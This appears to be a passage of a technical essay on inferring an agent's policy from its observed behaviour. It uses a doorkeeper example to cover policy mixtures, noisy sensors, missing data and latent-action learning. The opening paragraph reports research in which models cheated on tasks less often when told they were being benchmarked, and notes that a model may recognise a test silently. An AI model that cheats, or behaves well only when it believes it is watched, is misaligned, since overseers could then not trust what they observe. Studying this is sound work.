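Recognising a test sometimes seems to change what a model does, though it need not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, in which a line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than an older model on simulated coding work, even after excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the whole improvement, though a model can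 recognise a test without writing that down.

### A random draw or a random policy

Suppose an agency employs many doorkeepers. Half of them always open after a ring and the other half never do. At another agency, every doorkeeper tosses a fair coin at each ring to decide whether to open. An observer who sees each doorkeeper respond to only one ring cannot tell the agencies apart, even after watching 10,000 doorkeepers, because at both agencies a randomly chosen doorkeeper opens with probability 0.5.

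A second ring for the same doorkeeper does help:

| Response to two rings | Half always open, half never do | A coin toss at every ring |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, opens | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Opens, waits | 0 | 0.25 |
| Waits, opens | 0 | 0.25 |
| Waits, waits | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each doorkeeper who does the same thing twice doubles the odds in favour of the first agency, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. A single doorkeeper who opens once and waits once rules out the first agency.

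A third possibility is an agency where every doorkeeper tosses a coin at the first ring and then repeats that first response forever. This policy gives exactly the same probabilities as the mixed population for any number of rings. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved the general result in 1953. If an agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has observed or done, then drawing a fixed policy at random before it starts is equivalent to following a single policy that randomises as it goes.

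The single policy is the Bayes mixture from the previous section, with each policy's probability of being drawn as its prior weight. The product of the mixture's action probabilities along a run is Σ w(π) × G(π), which is also the probability that a policy drawn with weights w produces those actions. In the example, the mixture opens with probability 0.5 at the first ring. Once the doorkeeper has opened, only "always open" remains possible, so the mixture opens with probability 1 from then on.

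Conversely, suppose a doorkeeper who plans to toss a coin at each step instead makes all the tosses in advance, one for every possible history, and writes the results in a book. The book is a fixed policy drawn at random. Each history can occur at most once in a run, so the doorkeeper never uses the same toss twice, and an observer cannot tell whether the tosses were made in advance.

Without perfect recall, both directions can fail. If a doorkeeper cannot remember earlier rings, the book has only one entry for all of them. A doorkeeper who follows the book therefore responds to every ring in the same way, and cannot imitate one who tosses a fresh coin each time. A forgetful doorkeeper who randomises at each ring also cannot imitate the mixed population. If it opens with probability p at each ring, then over two rings it opens twice with probability p² and waits twice with probability (1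 − p)², and these cannot both be 0.5. A policy that depends on the full history assumes perfect recall, which agents with limited memory lack.

A longer record cannot distinguish the mixed population from the agency whose doorkeepers each toss one coin and stick to the result, but repeated runs of the same doorkeeper might. If someone could return a doorkeeper to the start of the job with no memory of the first run, one who always opens would open again, while one who tosses a coin at the first ring would open only half the time.

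### Doubt about one policy and variety among many

The weights in a mixture can describe either uncertainty about one shared policy or the known proportions of different policies in a population. Suppose all the doorkeepers at one agency follow the same manual, and the observer gives even odds to its rule being "always open after a ring" or "never open". At a second agency, the observer knows that half the doorkeepers follow one rule and half the other. The forecasts for a single doorkeeper are the same at both agencies, but the joint forecasts for two doorkeepers differ. If one doorkeeper opens after a ring, the observer at the first agency becomes certain that the next will too, while at the second agency the probability remains 0.5.

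In the formulas, the difference is whether the sum comes before or after the product. Let Gᵢ(π) be the agent factor for the i-th doorkeeper's record. If all of them share one unknown policy, the records together have probability proportional to

Σ w(π) × G₁(π) × G₂(π) × … × Gₘ(π)

for m doorkeepers. If each has a policy drawn independently from a population in which policy π has share λ(π), the sum applies to each doorkeeper separately:

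[Σ λ(π) × G₁(π)] × [Σ λ(π) × G₂(π)] × … × [Σ λ(π) × Gₘ(π)]

For three doorkeepers who each hear one ring and open, the agent factors give 0.5 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

An observer who assumes that different agents share one policy can mistake predictable agents for random ones. Suppose an observer watches 100 doorkeepers from the mixed agency for ten rings each and enters all 1,000 responses in one table. About half the responses are openings, so the observer forecasts an opening with probability close to 0.5 at each ring, even though each doorkeeper always responds the same way. If the observer kept a separate table for each doorkeeper, with starting counts of one for each response, the forecast probability of that doorkeeper's usual response would be 11/12, or about 0.92.

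Often the observer is uncertain in both ways, because the shares are also unknown. If seven of the first ten doorkeepers always open and three never do, an observer who started with a count of one for each kind gives a probability of 8/12 that the next will always open. The observer learns the shares from the doorkeepers already seen and uses them as the prior for each new one.

### Recovering the types in a population

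Learning the shares is harder when each type also randomises. Suppose half of the doorkeepers open with probability 0.7 at each ring and half with probability 0.3. In a second population, one fifth open with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4. In both populations, 50% of doorkeepers open at the first ring and 29% open at both of the first two. The other two-ring results also match, so we cannot tell the populations apart by watching each doorkeeper for two rings, however many doorkeepers we watch.

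A third ring does separate the two populations, but only slightly, since 18.5% of doorkeepers open all three times in the first and 19.7% in the second. An observer using all the possible results for three rings would need about 600 doorkeepers to reach typical odds of 20 to 1. In general, if each type has its own fixed probability of opening, a population of M types has 2M − 1 unknown numbers (M probabilities and M − 1 independent shares), and the observer needs at least 2M − 1 responses from each doorkeeper, or seven for four types.

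Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that changing circumstances can take the place of a longer record. They study records that follow the same people through several periods, along with covariates, which are recorded circumstances that may affect each choice. In a simple case, three periods are enough to identify the types, even if there are many of them, under three conditions:

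- The way the covariates change over time is the same for every type.
- The covariates can take at least as many values as there are types.
- Changes in the covariates affect the types' choices in sufficiently different ways.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a ring can be short or long, regardless of who is on duty. Half the doorkeepers open with probability 0.2 after a short ring and 0.9 after a long one. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The observer knows none of this, but can measure how often doorkeepers open at both of the first two rings. The matrix P lists these frequencies, with a row for each kind of first ring and a column for each kind of second ring, short before long. Q lists how often they open at all three rings when the third is short:

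P = [0.20, 0.30; 0.30, 0.65]

Q = [0.112, 0.144; 0.144, 0.228]

Each entry in P is a sum over the two types. The matching entry in Q is the same sum, except that each type's term has one more factor, its probability of opening after a short ring. Multiplying Q by the inverse of P isolates those extra factors:

Q × P⁻¹ = [0.74, −0.12; 0.63, 0.06]

The eigenvalues of this matrix sum to 0.80 and multiply to 0.12, so they are 0.2 and 0.6. These are the two types' probabilities of opening after a short ring. Repeating the calculation with a long third ring gives 0.9 and 0.7. Both calculations have the same eigenvectors, which can be used to match each short-ring probability with the long-ring probability of the same type.

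The conditions would fail here if there were more types than kinds of ring, because the matrices would be too small to have a separate eigenvalue for each type. They would also fail if one type's probabilities were exactly half the other's for both kinds of ring, because P would have no inverse. When the conditions hold, variety among agents is useful evidence. Differences between demonstrators can also help an observer who cannot see their actions, as a later section explains.

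This does not contradict Kuhn's theorem, because each doorkeeper in the example responds only to the current ring, which rules out a policy of tossing a coin once and then repeating the result. If a doorkeeper's last action can influence the next, a run of openings may come from habit instead of a stable type. Kasahara and Shimotsu find that the types can still be identified from six or more periods if each choice depends on the past only through the previous period and the rule stays the same over time. The extra periods let the observer compare people whose records match in the first, third and fifth periods. Among such people of a given type, the records for the second, fourth and sixth periods are independent of one another, so they can stand in for the three rings.

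Even then, the types must differ in a way that habit cannot reproduce. A doorkeeper who tosses a coin at the first ring and then always repeats the previous response satisfies both restrictions. We cannot distinguish a population of such doorkeepers from one in which half always open the door and half never do, however many periods we observe.

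## Hidden actions when the dynamics are known

An observer who can't see an agent's actions may still see what they cause. If the observer knows how likely each action is to produce each visible result, it can add up the probabilities of all the action sequences the agent might have followed:

P(record | π) = Σ E(o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

With two possible actions, a record of ten steps has 1,024 sequences to add up. The work shrinks if each action depends only on something the observer can see, such as the current state of the world. The sum then splits into one short sum per step. A move from state s to state s′ contributes the factor

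Σ π(a | s) × E(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. This shortcut fails for a policy that depends on the agent's own earlier actions, because those are hidden too.

### A door sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the observer hears every ring but can't see the door, and relies on a sensor that correctly reports whether the doorkeeper opened it 80% of the time. Under policy A, the probability that the sensor reads "open" after a ring is

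0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

After silence it is 0.26. Under policy B it is 0.5 in both cases. The sensor's errors move A's figures closer to 0.5, which makes A harder to distinguish from B.

Each sensor reading that fits A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.48, compared with 1.8 for a visible action. A reading that doesn't fit divides them by 1.92, compared with 5 for a visible action. The earlier record of ten visible actions favoured A by 357 to 1, but ten sensor readings with the same pattern favour A by only 50 to 1.

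If A is the true policy, a visible action provides 0.53 bits of evidence per step on average, and a sensor reading provides

0.74 × log₂(0.74 / 0.5) + 0.26 × log₂(0.26 / 0.5) = 0.17 bits

A sensor that is right four times out of five loses two thirds of the evidence, so the observer needs about three times as many steps. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits of evidence, which is typically about 8 steps with visible actions and 25 with the sensor.

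An observer who mistakes readings for actions will conclude that the doorkeeper opens after 74% of rings. If the doorkeeper opens with probability p, the sensor reads "open" with probability r = 0.2 + 0.6p, so p = (r − 0.2) / 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any random error in r, and if the sensor were right only half the time, the divisor would be zero. In short records the formula can give impossible probabilities, such as p ≈ 1.17 when nine of ten readings are "open".

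A Bayesian observer avoids this because the prior gives no weight to impossible policies. With a uniform prior on p, five openings after five rings give a forecast of 0.86 for the next ring, while five "open" readings give 0.81.

The readings also give evidence about each individual action, but how much depends on the policy. If the sensor reads "closed" after a ring, a doorkeeper who follows A probably opened the door anyway (0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69), but the probability is only 0.2 for one who follows B. The observer therefore needs to know the policy to interpret the same readings it must be inferred from.

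### Guessing the actions and the policy in turn

Šošić and colleagues deal with this circularity by sampling. Their observer sees every state the agent passes through and none of its actions. The policy is a table of action probabilities for each state, with the Dirichlet prior described earlier. For a simple table, the observer could sum out the actions directly, but the number of combinations becomes unmanageable in the richer models they go on to build. They use Gibbs sampling, which starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps:

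1. For each move in the record, guess the action at random, with probabilities proportional to π(a | s) × E(s′ | s, a).
2. Count the guessed actions in each state, add the prior's starting counts, and draw new action probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.

After enough rounds, policies appear roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The observer can then discard the guessed actions and keep the sampled policies.

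A "collapsed" version never draws a policy. It guesses each action using the current guesses about the others, giving each possible action the weight

(number of other guesses of that action in the same state + starting count) × E(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the sensor reads "closed" after one of ten rings, and the current guesses for the other nine are eight openings and one wait. With starting counts of one, opening gets a weight of (8 + 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 and waiting gets (1 + 1) × 0.8 = 1.6, so the next guess is "opened" with probability 0.53. The collapsed version usually needs fewer rounds, but it must update the actions in a given state one at a time. The ordinary version can update them all at once, so it may be better for large records.

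A table is of little use when an agent moves through a continuous space, because the agent never visits exactly the same point twice. Šošić and colleagues therefore group the states into clusters that share one set of action probabilities, and sample the grouping along with the actions. In their most successful model, each visited state links either to itself or to another visited state, and links to nearby states are more likely than links to distant ones. States joined by a chain of links form a cluster, so the observer doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

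The researchers tested these models on a simulated agent that tries to circle a point on a plane. It can move in 24 directions, 15 degrees apart. Each step has length 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis, so the chosen direction is the closest of the 24 to the actual movement in only about half the steps. The agent sees only which of sixteen regions it is in. It has eight local policies, each used in two regions, and each policy picks at random among the best direction and its two neighbours. The observer received ten trajectories of 100 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

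A model with the correct number of local policies but no bias toward grouping nearby states did hardly better than an untrained one. The agent visits each point only once, and one uncertain estimate of an action isn't enough to identify which of several overlapping policies produced it. All the models with this bias recovered the main patterns. The link-based model was the most accurate, and its posterior for the number of local policies peaked at the true number, eight. Its errors were largest at the borders between regions.

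The test suited the method, since the agent had a few local policies in compact regions and the observer knew the exact distribution of the noise. To make predictions for unvisited states, Šošić and colleagues also assume that each one has the same local policy as the nearest visited state. They freeze the model after the demonstrations because adding unvisited states would change its conclusions about the visited ones.

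### Why the dynamics must be known

The door sensor raises the same ambiguity as unknown dynamics. If it reads "open" after 74% of rings, it may be right 80% of the time while the doorkeeper opens after 90% of rings, or it may always be right while the doorkeeper opens after 74%. The next section covers ways to tell these explanations apart.

Small errors in the assumed dynamics cause only limited errors in the inferred policy. Šošić and colleagues point out that their method examines one move at a time, whereas errors can build up in methods that reconstruct the agent's planning over many steps. Suppose the sensor is right 85% of the time, but the observer believes it is right 80% of the time. If the doorkeeper follows A, the observer will eventually estimate the probability of opening after a ring as 0.97 instead of 0.9. A longer record will neither increase nor remove this error.

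### One best estimate instead of a posterior

Expectation-maximisation (EM) also alternates between actions and policy, but it calculates the probability of each hidden action under the current policy instead of guessing the action at random. It then sets the policy to match the expected action frequencies, which never lowers the likelihood.

Suppose the sensor reads "open" after seven of ten rings, and EM starts from p = 0.5. Each "open" reading counts as 0.8 of an opening and each "closed" reading as 0.2, for a total of 6.2 openings, so the new estimate of p is 0.62. With p = 0.62, the same readings count as 6.9 openings, so the estimate rises to 0.69. It then rises to 0.74 and converges to 0.83.

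This value makes the readings most probable, but ten noisy readings leave a lot of doubt about it. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.72, and the central 90% of the posterior runs from 0.37 to 0.97. EM gives only a point estimate. If nine of the ten readings were "open", that estimate would approach p = 1, which would mean the doorkeeper always answers a ring.

Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl used EM in *Policy recognition via expectation maximization* (2016) before they developed the Bayesian method. They later reported that the EM method handles only finite state spaces and deterministic policies. It could not represent policy B. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes how other researchers use EM to infer an agent's reward when parts of its path are unobserved.

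Another shortcut is to find the single most probable action sequence and treat it as if the observer had seen it. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (2023) does this with neural networks. The system learns a model of the environment, uses it to fill in a demonstrator's missing actions, and then applies ordinary imitation learning. If the environment is deterministic and every action has a different effect, the true sequence is the most probable one under a correct model. With a noisy sensor, the most probable sequence is often wrong. For a doorkeeper known to follow A, "opened" is the most probable action after every ring, whatever the sensor reads. An observer who filled in the record this way would conclude that the doorkeeper opens after 100% of rings.

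### Actions that have the same effect

Suppose the doorkeeper can open the door with either hand, and the sensor responds in the same way to both. The probability of an "open" reading is

[π(left) + π(right)] × 0.8 + π(wait) × 0.2

The observations depend only on the sum of the probabilities of using each hand. From a long record, the observer can learn that the doorkeeper opens after 90% of rings, but not how often the doorkeeper uses each hand. The observer's beliefs about that split come entirely from the prior. If the Dirichlet prior starts with a count of one for each action, every split between the hands is equally probable at the start and remains so however long the record gets.

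This can be hard to see from a single result. One round of Gibbs sampling may draw a policy that nearly always uses the left hand, and only the spread across many rounds shows that the record contains no information about which hand the agent uses. EM never changes the split it starts with, because it divides the openings between the hands in proportion to the current policy. If it starts with nine left-handed openings for every right-handed one, it ends with the same ratio, which a reader could mistake for something inferred from the record.

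Listing both hands also raises the prior probability of opening the door from 1/2 to 2/3, since two of the three actions now open it. Unlike the split, this effect fades as readings accumulate. It still matters when the observer doesn't know what the agent can do. Šošić and colleagues suggest listing many hypothetical actions in that case, as long as the observer can model the effects of each, but a list full of near-duplicates would make the prior favour whatever the duplicates do.

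This problem can also arise when every action has different effects. Suppose the doorkeeper can also leave the door ajar, and the sensor then reads "open" half the time. A doorkeeper who always leaves it ajar produces "open" readings as often as one who opens it half the time and waits the other half. In general, the observer can recover all the action probabilities in a state only if no mixture of some actions has the same visible effects as a mixture of others. With a sensor that has two possible readings, this requires that there be at most two actions.

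When two actions have the same effect in some state, observing more agents doesn't help distinguish the actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* finds that even varied demonstrators reveal only the two actions' combined probability in that state.

Such ambiguity seems to be common in robotics. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated task in which a robot manipulates a cube. They sampled target outcomes and searched for different action sequences to reach each one. For 95% of the targets, they found at least two clearly different sequences that came within a fixed tolerance of the target.

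If some steps have visible actions, the observer can use them to estimate how to split the probability between actions. In an example from Ki and colleagues, one action led to a certain outcome three times and another led to it five times, so the observer assigns them probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8 whenever that outcome occurs. These figures come from how often the agent took each action, which the observer can't learn from the outcome alone.

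An observer doesn't need to know the split to forecast whether the door will open, but would need it if the doorkeeper moved to a door that only the right hand can open. The split also matters to an imitator if the actions earn different rewards. Ki and colleagues describe two equally common actions that have the same outcome but earn rewards of 1 and 0. An imitator that reproduces the even split earns 0.5 on average, when it could have earned 1.

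### Actions that are missing for a reason

When the observer sees only some of the actions, it matters why the others are missing. Suppose the observer hears every ring, and a clerk logs every opening but only half of the waits. If the doorkeeper follows B, 100 steps produce on average 50 logged openings, 25 logged waits and 25 gaps. An observer who counts only the logged actions will estimate the opening rate as 50/75, or about 0.67, when it is actually 0.5. A longer log will make the observer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

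An observer who knows the clerk's habit can correct this, because every gap must be a wait. If a gap could be one of several actions, the observer multiplies the probability of each possible action by the probability that the clerk would have logged or omitted it, then sums over the missing actions. *State-Dependent Missingness in Hidden Markov Models* uses this "full" likelihood for sequences whose gaps depend on a hidden state, as can happen when patients drop out of a clinical trial.

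If the observer doesn't know the clerk's habit, the gaps are ambiguous. If the doorkeeper opens two thirds of the time and the clerk forgets a random quarter of all entries, the record also has 50 openings, 25 waits and 25 gaps per 100 steps.

Statisticians sort gaps into three kinds, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, define them by what influences the gaps. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are independent of everything in the record. They are missing at random if, given the variables that are always recorded, the gaps don't depend on anything else. Otherwise they are missing not at random. The table shows what an observer would get by counting log entries for a doorkeeper who follows A, when the bell rings half the time:

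| What the clerk omits | Kind of gap | Opening rate after a ring | After silence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Half of all entries | Completely at random | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Half of the entries after silence | At random | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Half of the waits | Not at random | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

When the clerk omits entries after silence, the overall rate is wrong but the policy is still right, because omitting entries for one history without regard to the action doesn't change the proportions of openings and waits among them. The probability of each gap is the same whichever action the doorkeeper took, so it cancels from the likelihood when the observer compares policies, as the environment factor W does. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, add that the process behind the gaps must not share parameters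 with the model of interest. If careless doorkeepers tended to have careless clerks, the number of gaps would be evidence about the policy.

Gaps that depend on the missing action itself are harder to deal with. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a survey in which the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to report their incomes. If income is the only variable, no amount of data will recover its true distribution. But they show that a second variable, recorded for everyone, can sometimes solve the problem. It must be related to the missing variable and must not affect the gaps except through that variable.

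The bell can play this role if the clerk's omissions depend only on what the doorkeeper did. Suppose the doorkeeper follows A. In the log, 90% of openings and 10% of waits come after a ring. The clerk omits waits without regard to the bell, so the same percentages hold for all openings and all waits, logged or not. The observer also knows that the bell rang in half of all steps. If x is the true share of steps with an opening, then

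0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.5

so x = 0.5. The probability of opening after a ring is then 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is correct, and the observer never needed to know how many waits the clerk omits.

The same calculation fails for B, who ignores the bell, because the bell then gives no information about B's missing actions. Half of B's openings and half of B's waits come after a ring, so the equation becomes 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, which is true for every x. The door sensor would help if it recorded every step. In the logged steps, it reads "open" for 80% of openings and 20% of waits, and over all steps it reads "open" half the time. So 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, and x is again 0.5.

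Some quantities can be estimated correctly from a biased log even without a correction. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal give the example of case–control studies, in which people with a disease and people without it have different chances of being sampled. The sample gives the wrong overall rate of disease but the right odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease between groups.

For a doorkeeper who follows A, the odds of opening are 9 to 1 after a ring and 1 to 9 after silence, a ratio of 81. Omitting half of the waits from the log doubles both odds and leaves the ratio at 81. B's logged odds are 2 to 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1. The observer can therefore tell that A responds to the bell and B doesn't, despite the missing waits. This fails if the clerk protects the doorkeeper by hiding unanswered rings. If the clerk omits eight out of nine waits after a ring and logs everything else,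 B appears to open after 90% of rings and 50% of silences, and so appears to respond to the bell.

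## Hidden actions when the dynamics are unknown

Suppose the observer no longer knows how often the door sensor is right. It reads "open" after 74% of rings, as it does when it is right 80% of the time and the doorkeeper opens after 90% of rings. But a doorkeeper who opens after 80% of rings would produce the same readings if the sensor were right 90% of the time:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A doorkeeper who opens after 10% of rings would do the same if the sensor were right only 20% of the time, because this is the original case with the names of the two actions swapped.

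If p is the probability of opening after a ring, c is the probability that the sensor is right, and r is the rate of "open" readings, then

(2p − 1) × (2c − 1) = 2r − 1

A long record determines r, and therefore the product on the left, but not the two factors. Suppose the observer initially gives equal weight to every value of p and to every value of c above 0.5. After an unlimited number of rings, the posterior for p still runs from 0.74 to 1, with a mean of 0.85. Readings after silence don't separate the factors either, because they depend on another unknown, the probability of opening after silence.

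The observer can still forecast the sensor's readings perfectly, since every combination on this curve predicts the same readings. The ambiguity matters when the observer wants to forecast the door's state, or when someone replaces the sensor.

Felix Schur proves in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* that this trade-off between policy and dynamics is general. He gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing, which could mean that the television is broken or that someone outside the picture has a remote control. The proof needs only a state with two equally likely outcomes. Each of two actions might guarantee a different outcome, or might lead to that outcome only three quarters of the time. If the agent takes each action half the time, the observations are the same in both cases.

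*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) points out that video is also ambiguous because different physical movements can produce the same change in the picture.

### Comparing demonstrators who behave differently

Schur addresses this by observing several demonstrators in the same environment. For example, if a television's channel changes equally often no matter who is watching, the natural explanation is that the television is changing it, but if the rate depends on who is watching, the viewers must be influencing it.

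The observer must know which demonstrator produced each part of the record and how many actions are available. The demonstrator's identity may also affect the next observation only through the action, much like the "instruments" that a later section uses for hidden inputs. This condition would fail if one doorkeeper slammed the door and so triggered the sensor more reliably than the others.

For each state, the problem then becomes one of splitting a matrix into two:

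P = T × Π

Each column of P lists the probabilities of one demonstrator's next observations, which the observer can estimate from the record. T contains the dynamics, with a column for each action, and Π contains the policies, with a column for each demonstrator.

Suppose one doorkeeper opens after 90% of rings and another after 30%, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. With "open" before "closed" and opening before waiting, the matrices are

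P = [0.74, 0.38; 0.26, 0.62]

T = [0.8, 0.2; 0.2, 0.8]

Π = [0.9, 0.3; 0.1, 0.7]

Many other pairs of matrices have the same product. The sensor might be perfect, in which case the first doorkeeper opens after 74% of rings and the second after 38%. Or the first doorkeeper might always open and the second never, with a sensor that reads "open" after 74% of openings and 38% of waits. Observing demonstrators who behave differently therefore narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. If opening makes an "open" reading more likely, the first doorkeeper must open after at least 58% of rings and the second after at most 51%.

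Of the remaining factorisations, Schur chooses the one with the smallest det(TᵀT), the squared volume spanned by the columns of T. This choice gives the actions only as much influence as is needed to explain the differences between demonstrators. With two actions and two possible readings, the determinant is (u − v)², where u and v are the rates of "open" readings after opening and after waiting. It is 0.36 for the true sensor, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.13 if u = 0.74 and v = 0.38.

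The criterion therefore wrongly chooses 0.74 and 0.38. Every observed rate must lie between u and v, so the gap is smallest when u and v equal the highest and lowest observed rates. The criterion gives the right answer only if one doorkeeper always opens after a ring and another never does. Their rates would be 0.8 and 0.2, the sensor's true rates, and the observer could then work out every other doorkeeper's policy.

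Schur's theorem requires, in general, that the policies in Π be "sufficiently scattered". With two actions, one demonstrator must always take the first action and another must always take the second. The requirement is less strict with three actions. Each possible policy can then be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each action. The demonstrators' policies must surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, touching it only where the circle touches the triangle's sides.

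Suppose doorkeepers can open the door, wait, or leave it ajar. Six doorkeepers covering all six combinations would be enough if each avoided one action and split the other two 70 to 30, even though none always takes the same action. Each action must have some doorkeepers who never take it, and in this example the split between the other two actions must be more lopsided than two to one. With milder splits, a smaller set of action effects may fit the record equally well. The sensor would also need at least three possible readings.

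Even when these conditions hold, the observer can't recover the actions' names. It knows that there are two actions with certain effects, but not which one is "open". The names could also differ from state to state, so that action 1 means opening after a ring and waiting after silence. Schur shows that the names can't vary in this way if the states form one connected space and each action's effects change smoothly across it, as they might for a robot arm. A few labelled actions are then enough to identify the names in every state. Rings and silences aren't connected in this way, so the doorkeeper's observer would need a label for each.

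Schur also outlines a method for finite records. It fits neural networks for T and Π by maximum likelihood, with one penalty on the volume of T and another that applies when the learned policies become too similar. Likelihood alone is not enough, because a network can fit the record well even when all its actions have the same effect.

### Filling in actions from labelled examples

A more direct solution is to measure the dynamics. Anyone who operates the door while watching the sensor can estimate how often the sensor is right, even if they aren't the doorkeeper whose policy is being inferred. After 100 steps, the estimated accuracy is typically off by 0.04, which would lead an observer to estimate the doorkeeper's opening rate as 0.85 or 0.96 instead of 0.9. After 1,000 steps, the estimated rate would be 0.88 or 0.92.

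Researchers usually skip the sensor model and train an inverse model, which predicts an action from the observations before and after it. They use it to fill in the missing actions and then apply ordinary imitation learning. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, describe two earlier methods of this kind. In behavioural cloning from observation (2018), the learner acts in the environment, trains an inverse model on the results and uses it to label the demonstrations. This can be slow, because the learner may struggle to reach the situations in the demonstrations. Video pretraining (2022) trains the inverse model on a small set of recordings with known actions and then labels a much larger collection of web videos.

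When the dynamics are noisy, an inverse model also carries over the policy of whoever produced its training data. Suppose the observer trains one on a doorkeeper who follows policy B and opens half the time. The model learns that an "open" reading means an opening with probability 0.8 and a "closed" reading means one with probability 0.2. Applied to a doorkeeper who follows A, it gives an opening rate after rings of

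0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64

although the true rate is 0.9. More labelled data from B would not help, but the problem disappears in a deterministic environment where every action has a different effect.

### Learning stand-ins for actions

Schmidt and Jiang removed the labels from all but the last stage. Their method, latent action policies (LAPO), replaces each missing action with a latent action, a short code that accounts for the change between two video frames. It has four steps:

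1. An inverse model receives the frames before and after a change and produces a code. A forward model receives the earlier frames and the code, and tries to predict the later frame. Training adjusts both models together to reduce the squared error of the prediction.
2. The inverse model then assigns a code to every change in the videos.
3. A third network learns to predict the code from the frames that come before the change. This is the latent policy.
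4. A small decoder, trained on transitions with known actions, translates codes into real actions.

The code must be too small to hold a whole frame, or the inverse model could copy the later frame into it. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so a small code is most useful if it describes what changed. Schmidt and Jiang reasoned that the agent's action is often the shortest description of that change, at least in a deterministic environment. They also restricted the codes to combinations from a limited set, which makes the inverse model more likely to use the same code for the same action in different places.

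They tested LAPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, using about 8 million frames of play by trained expert programs. In most of the games, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the real actions. A decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled transitions performed as well as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did after 4 million steps of play. After 4 million steps of practice in the game, the latent policy matched the experts on average and beat them in 9 of the 16 games, while the standard algorithm reached 44% of expert performance.

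The codes were less tidy in games where the screen shows only part of the level. The forward model cannot predict the new scenery that appears as the player moves, so the code has to describe the scenery too. Some real actions also had several clusters. In one game each action had four, probably because the same action has different effects in different places. Schmidt and Jiang think this explains why more labels eventually stopped improving the decoder, which received the code but not the situation. They add that if an action has a delayed effect, the method places the action when the effect appears.

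The method resolves the trade-off between policy and dynamics by attributing as much of the change to the agent as the code can hold. In the doorkeeper's record, the code that best predicts the next sensor reading is that reading itself. The latent policy then has the doorkeeper "open" after 74% of rings, as does a decoder that maps each code to its most common action. This figure would be correct if the sensor were always accurate. Schur's criterion instead tends to attribute as little of the change as possible to the agent. With only one doorkeeper, the smallest possible volume is zero, which means that opening the door has no effect on the sensor.

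### When a latent action matches a real one

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, works out when LAPO's codes correspond to the real actions. Lachapelle asks for three properties:

- **Determinism:** the same action in the same state always gets the same code.
- **Disentanglement:** the code depends only on the action, so it means the same thing in every state.
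- **Informativeness:** different actions get different codes.

Together, these mean that in the final step the decoder only has to learn which code stands for which action, so one labelled example of each action would be enough. Without disentanglement, code 1 might mean "left" in one state and "right" in another, and the decoder would have to learn a separate mapping for each region of the state space.

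The analysis assumes a finite number of actions and an environment that adds no randomness of its own. It also adds a term to LAPO's training objective that penalises the inverse model for being unsure which code to use. There are four further assumptions:

1. Each action's effect changes continuously with the state.
2. In every state, different actions have different effects.
3. The states where the agent takes a given action form one connected region.
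4. For any two actions, there are states where the agent sometimes takes one and sometimes the other.

Lachapelle proves that, with unlimited data and at least as many codes as actions, the best-fitting models satisfy determinism under assumptions 1 and 2. Adding assumption 3 gives disentanglement, and adding assumption 4 gives informativeness.

The inverse model must vary continuously, and the penalty makes its choice of code deterministic everywhere, so it cannot switch from one code to another within a connected region. If the regions for two actions overlap, the actions lead to different results from a shared state, and the forward model cannot predict both results from a single code. If the regions did not overlap, one code could serve for both actions, because the state would determine which result to predict.

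The method can fail in two simple ways. If the size of the code is unrestricted, the inverse model can copy the whole next frame into it, which makes the predictions perfect but the code useless. If the policy is deterministic, the forward model can learn what the agent does in each state and predict the result without the code. For example, if a doorkeeper always opens after a ring and always waits after silence, the forward model can predict whether the door will open from whether the bell rang. Pooling data from several demonstrators can help, since the data then contain different actions in the same state even if each demonstrator is perfectly predictable.

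Schur shows that one demonstrator is not enough, whereas Lachapelle needs only one policy. The two results are consistent because Lachapelle assumes a deterministic environment. In the television example, this means that the channel never changes by itself, so every change must come from a viewer. Lachapelle's result also covers only the version of the method with the added penalty and a continuous inverse model. Lachapelle conjectures that the original method of restricting codes could in principle allow the codes to change meaning abruptly.

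### What the codes record in practice

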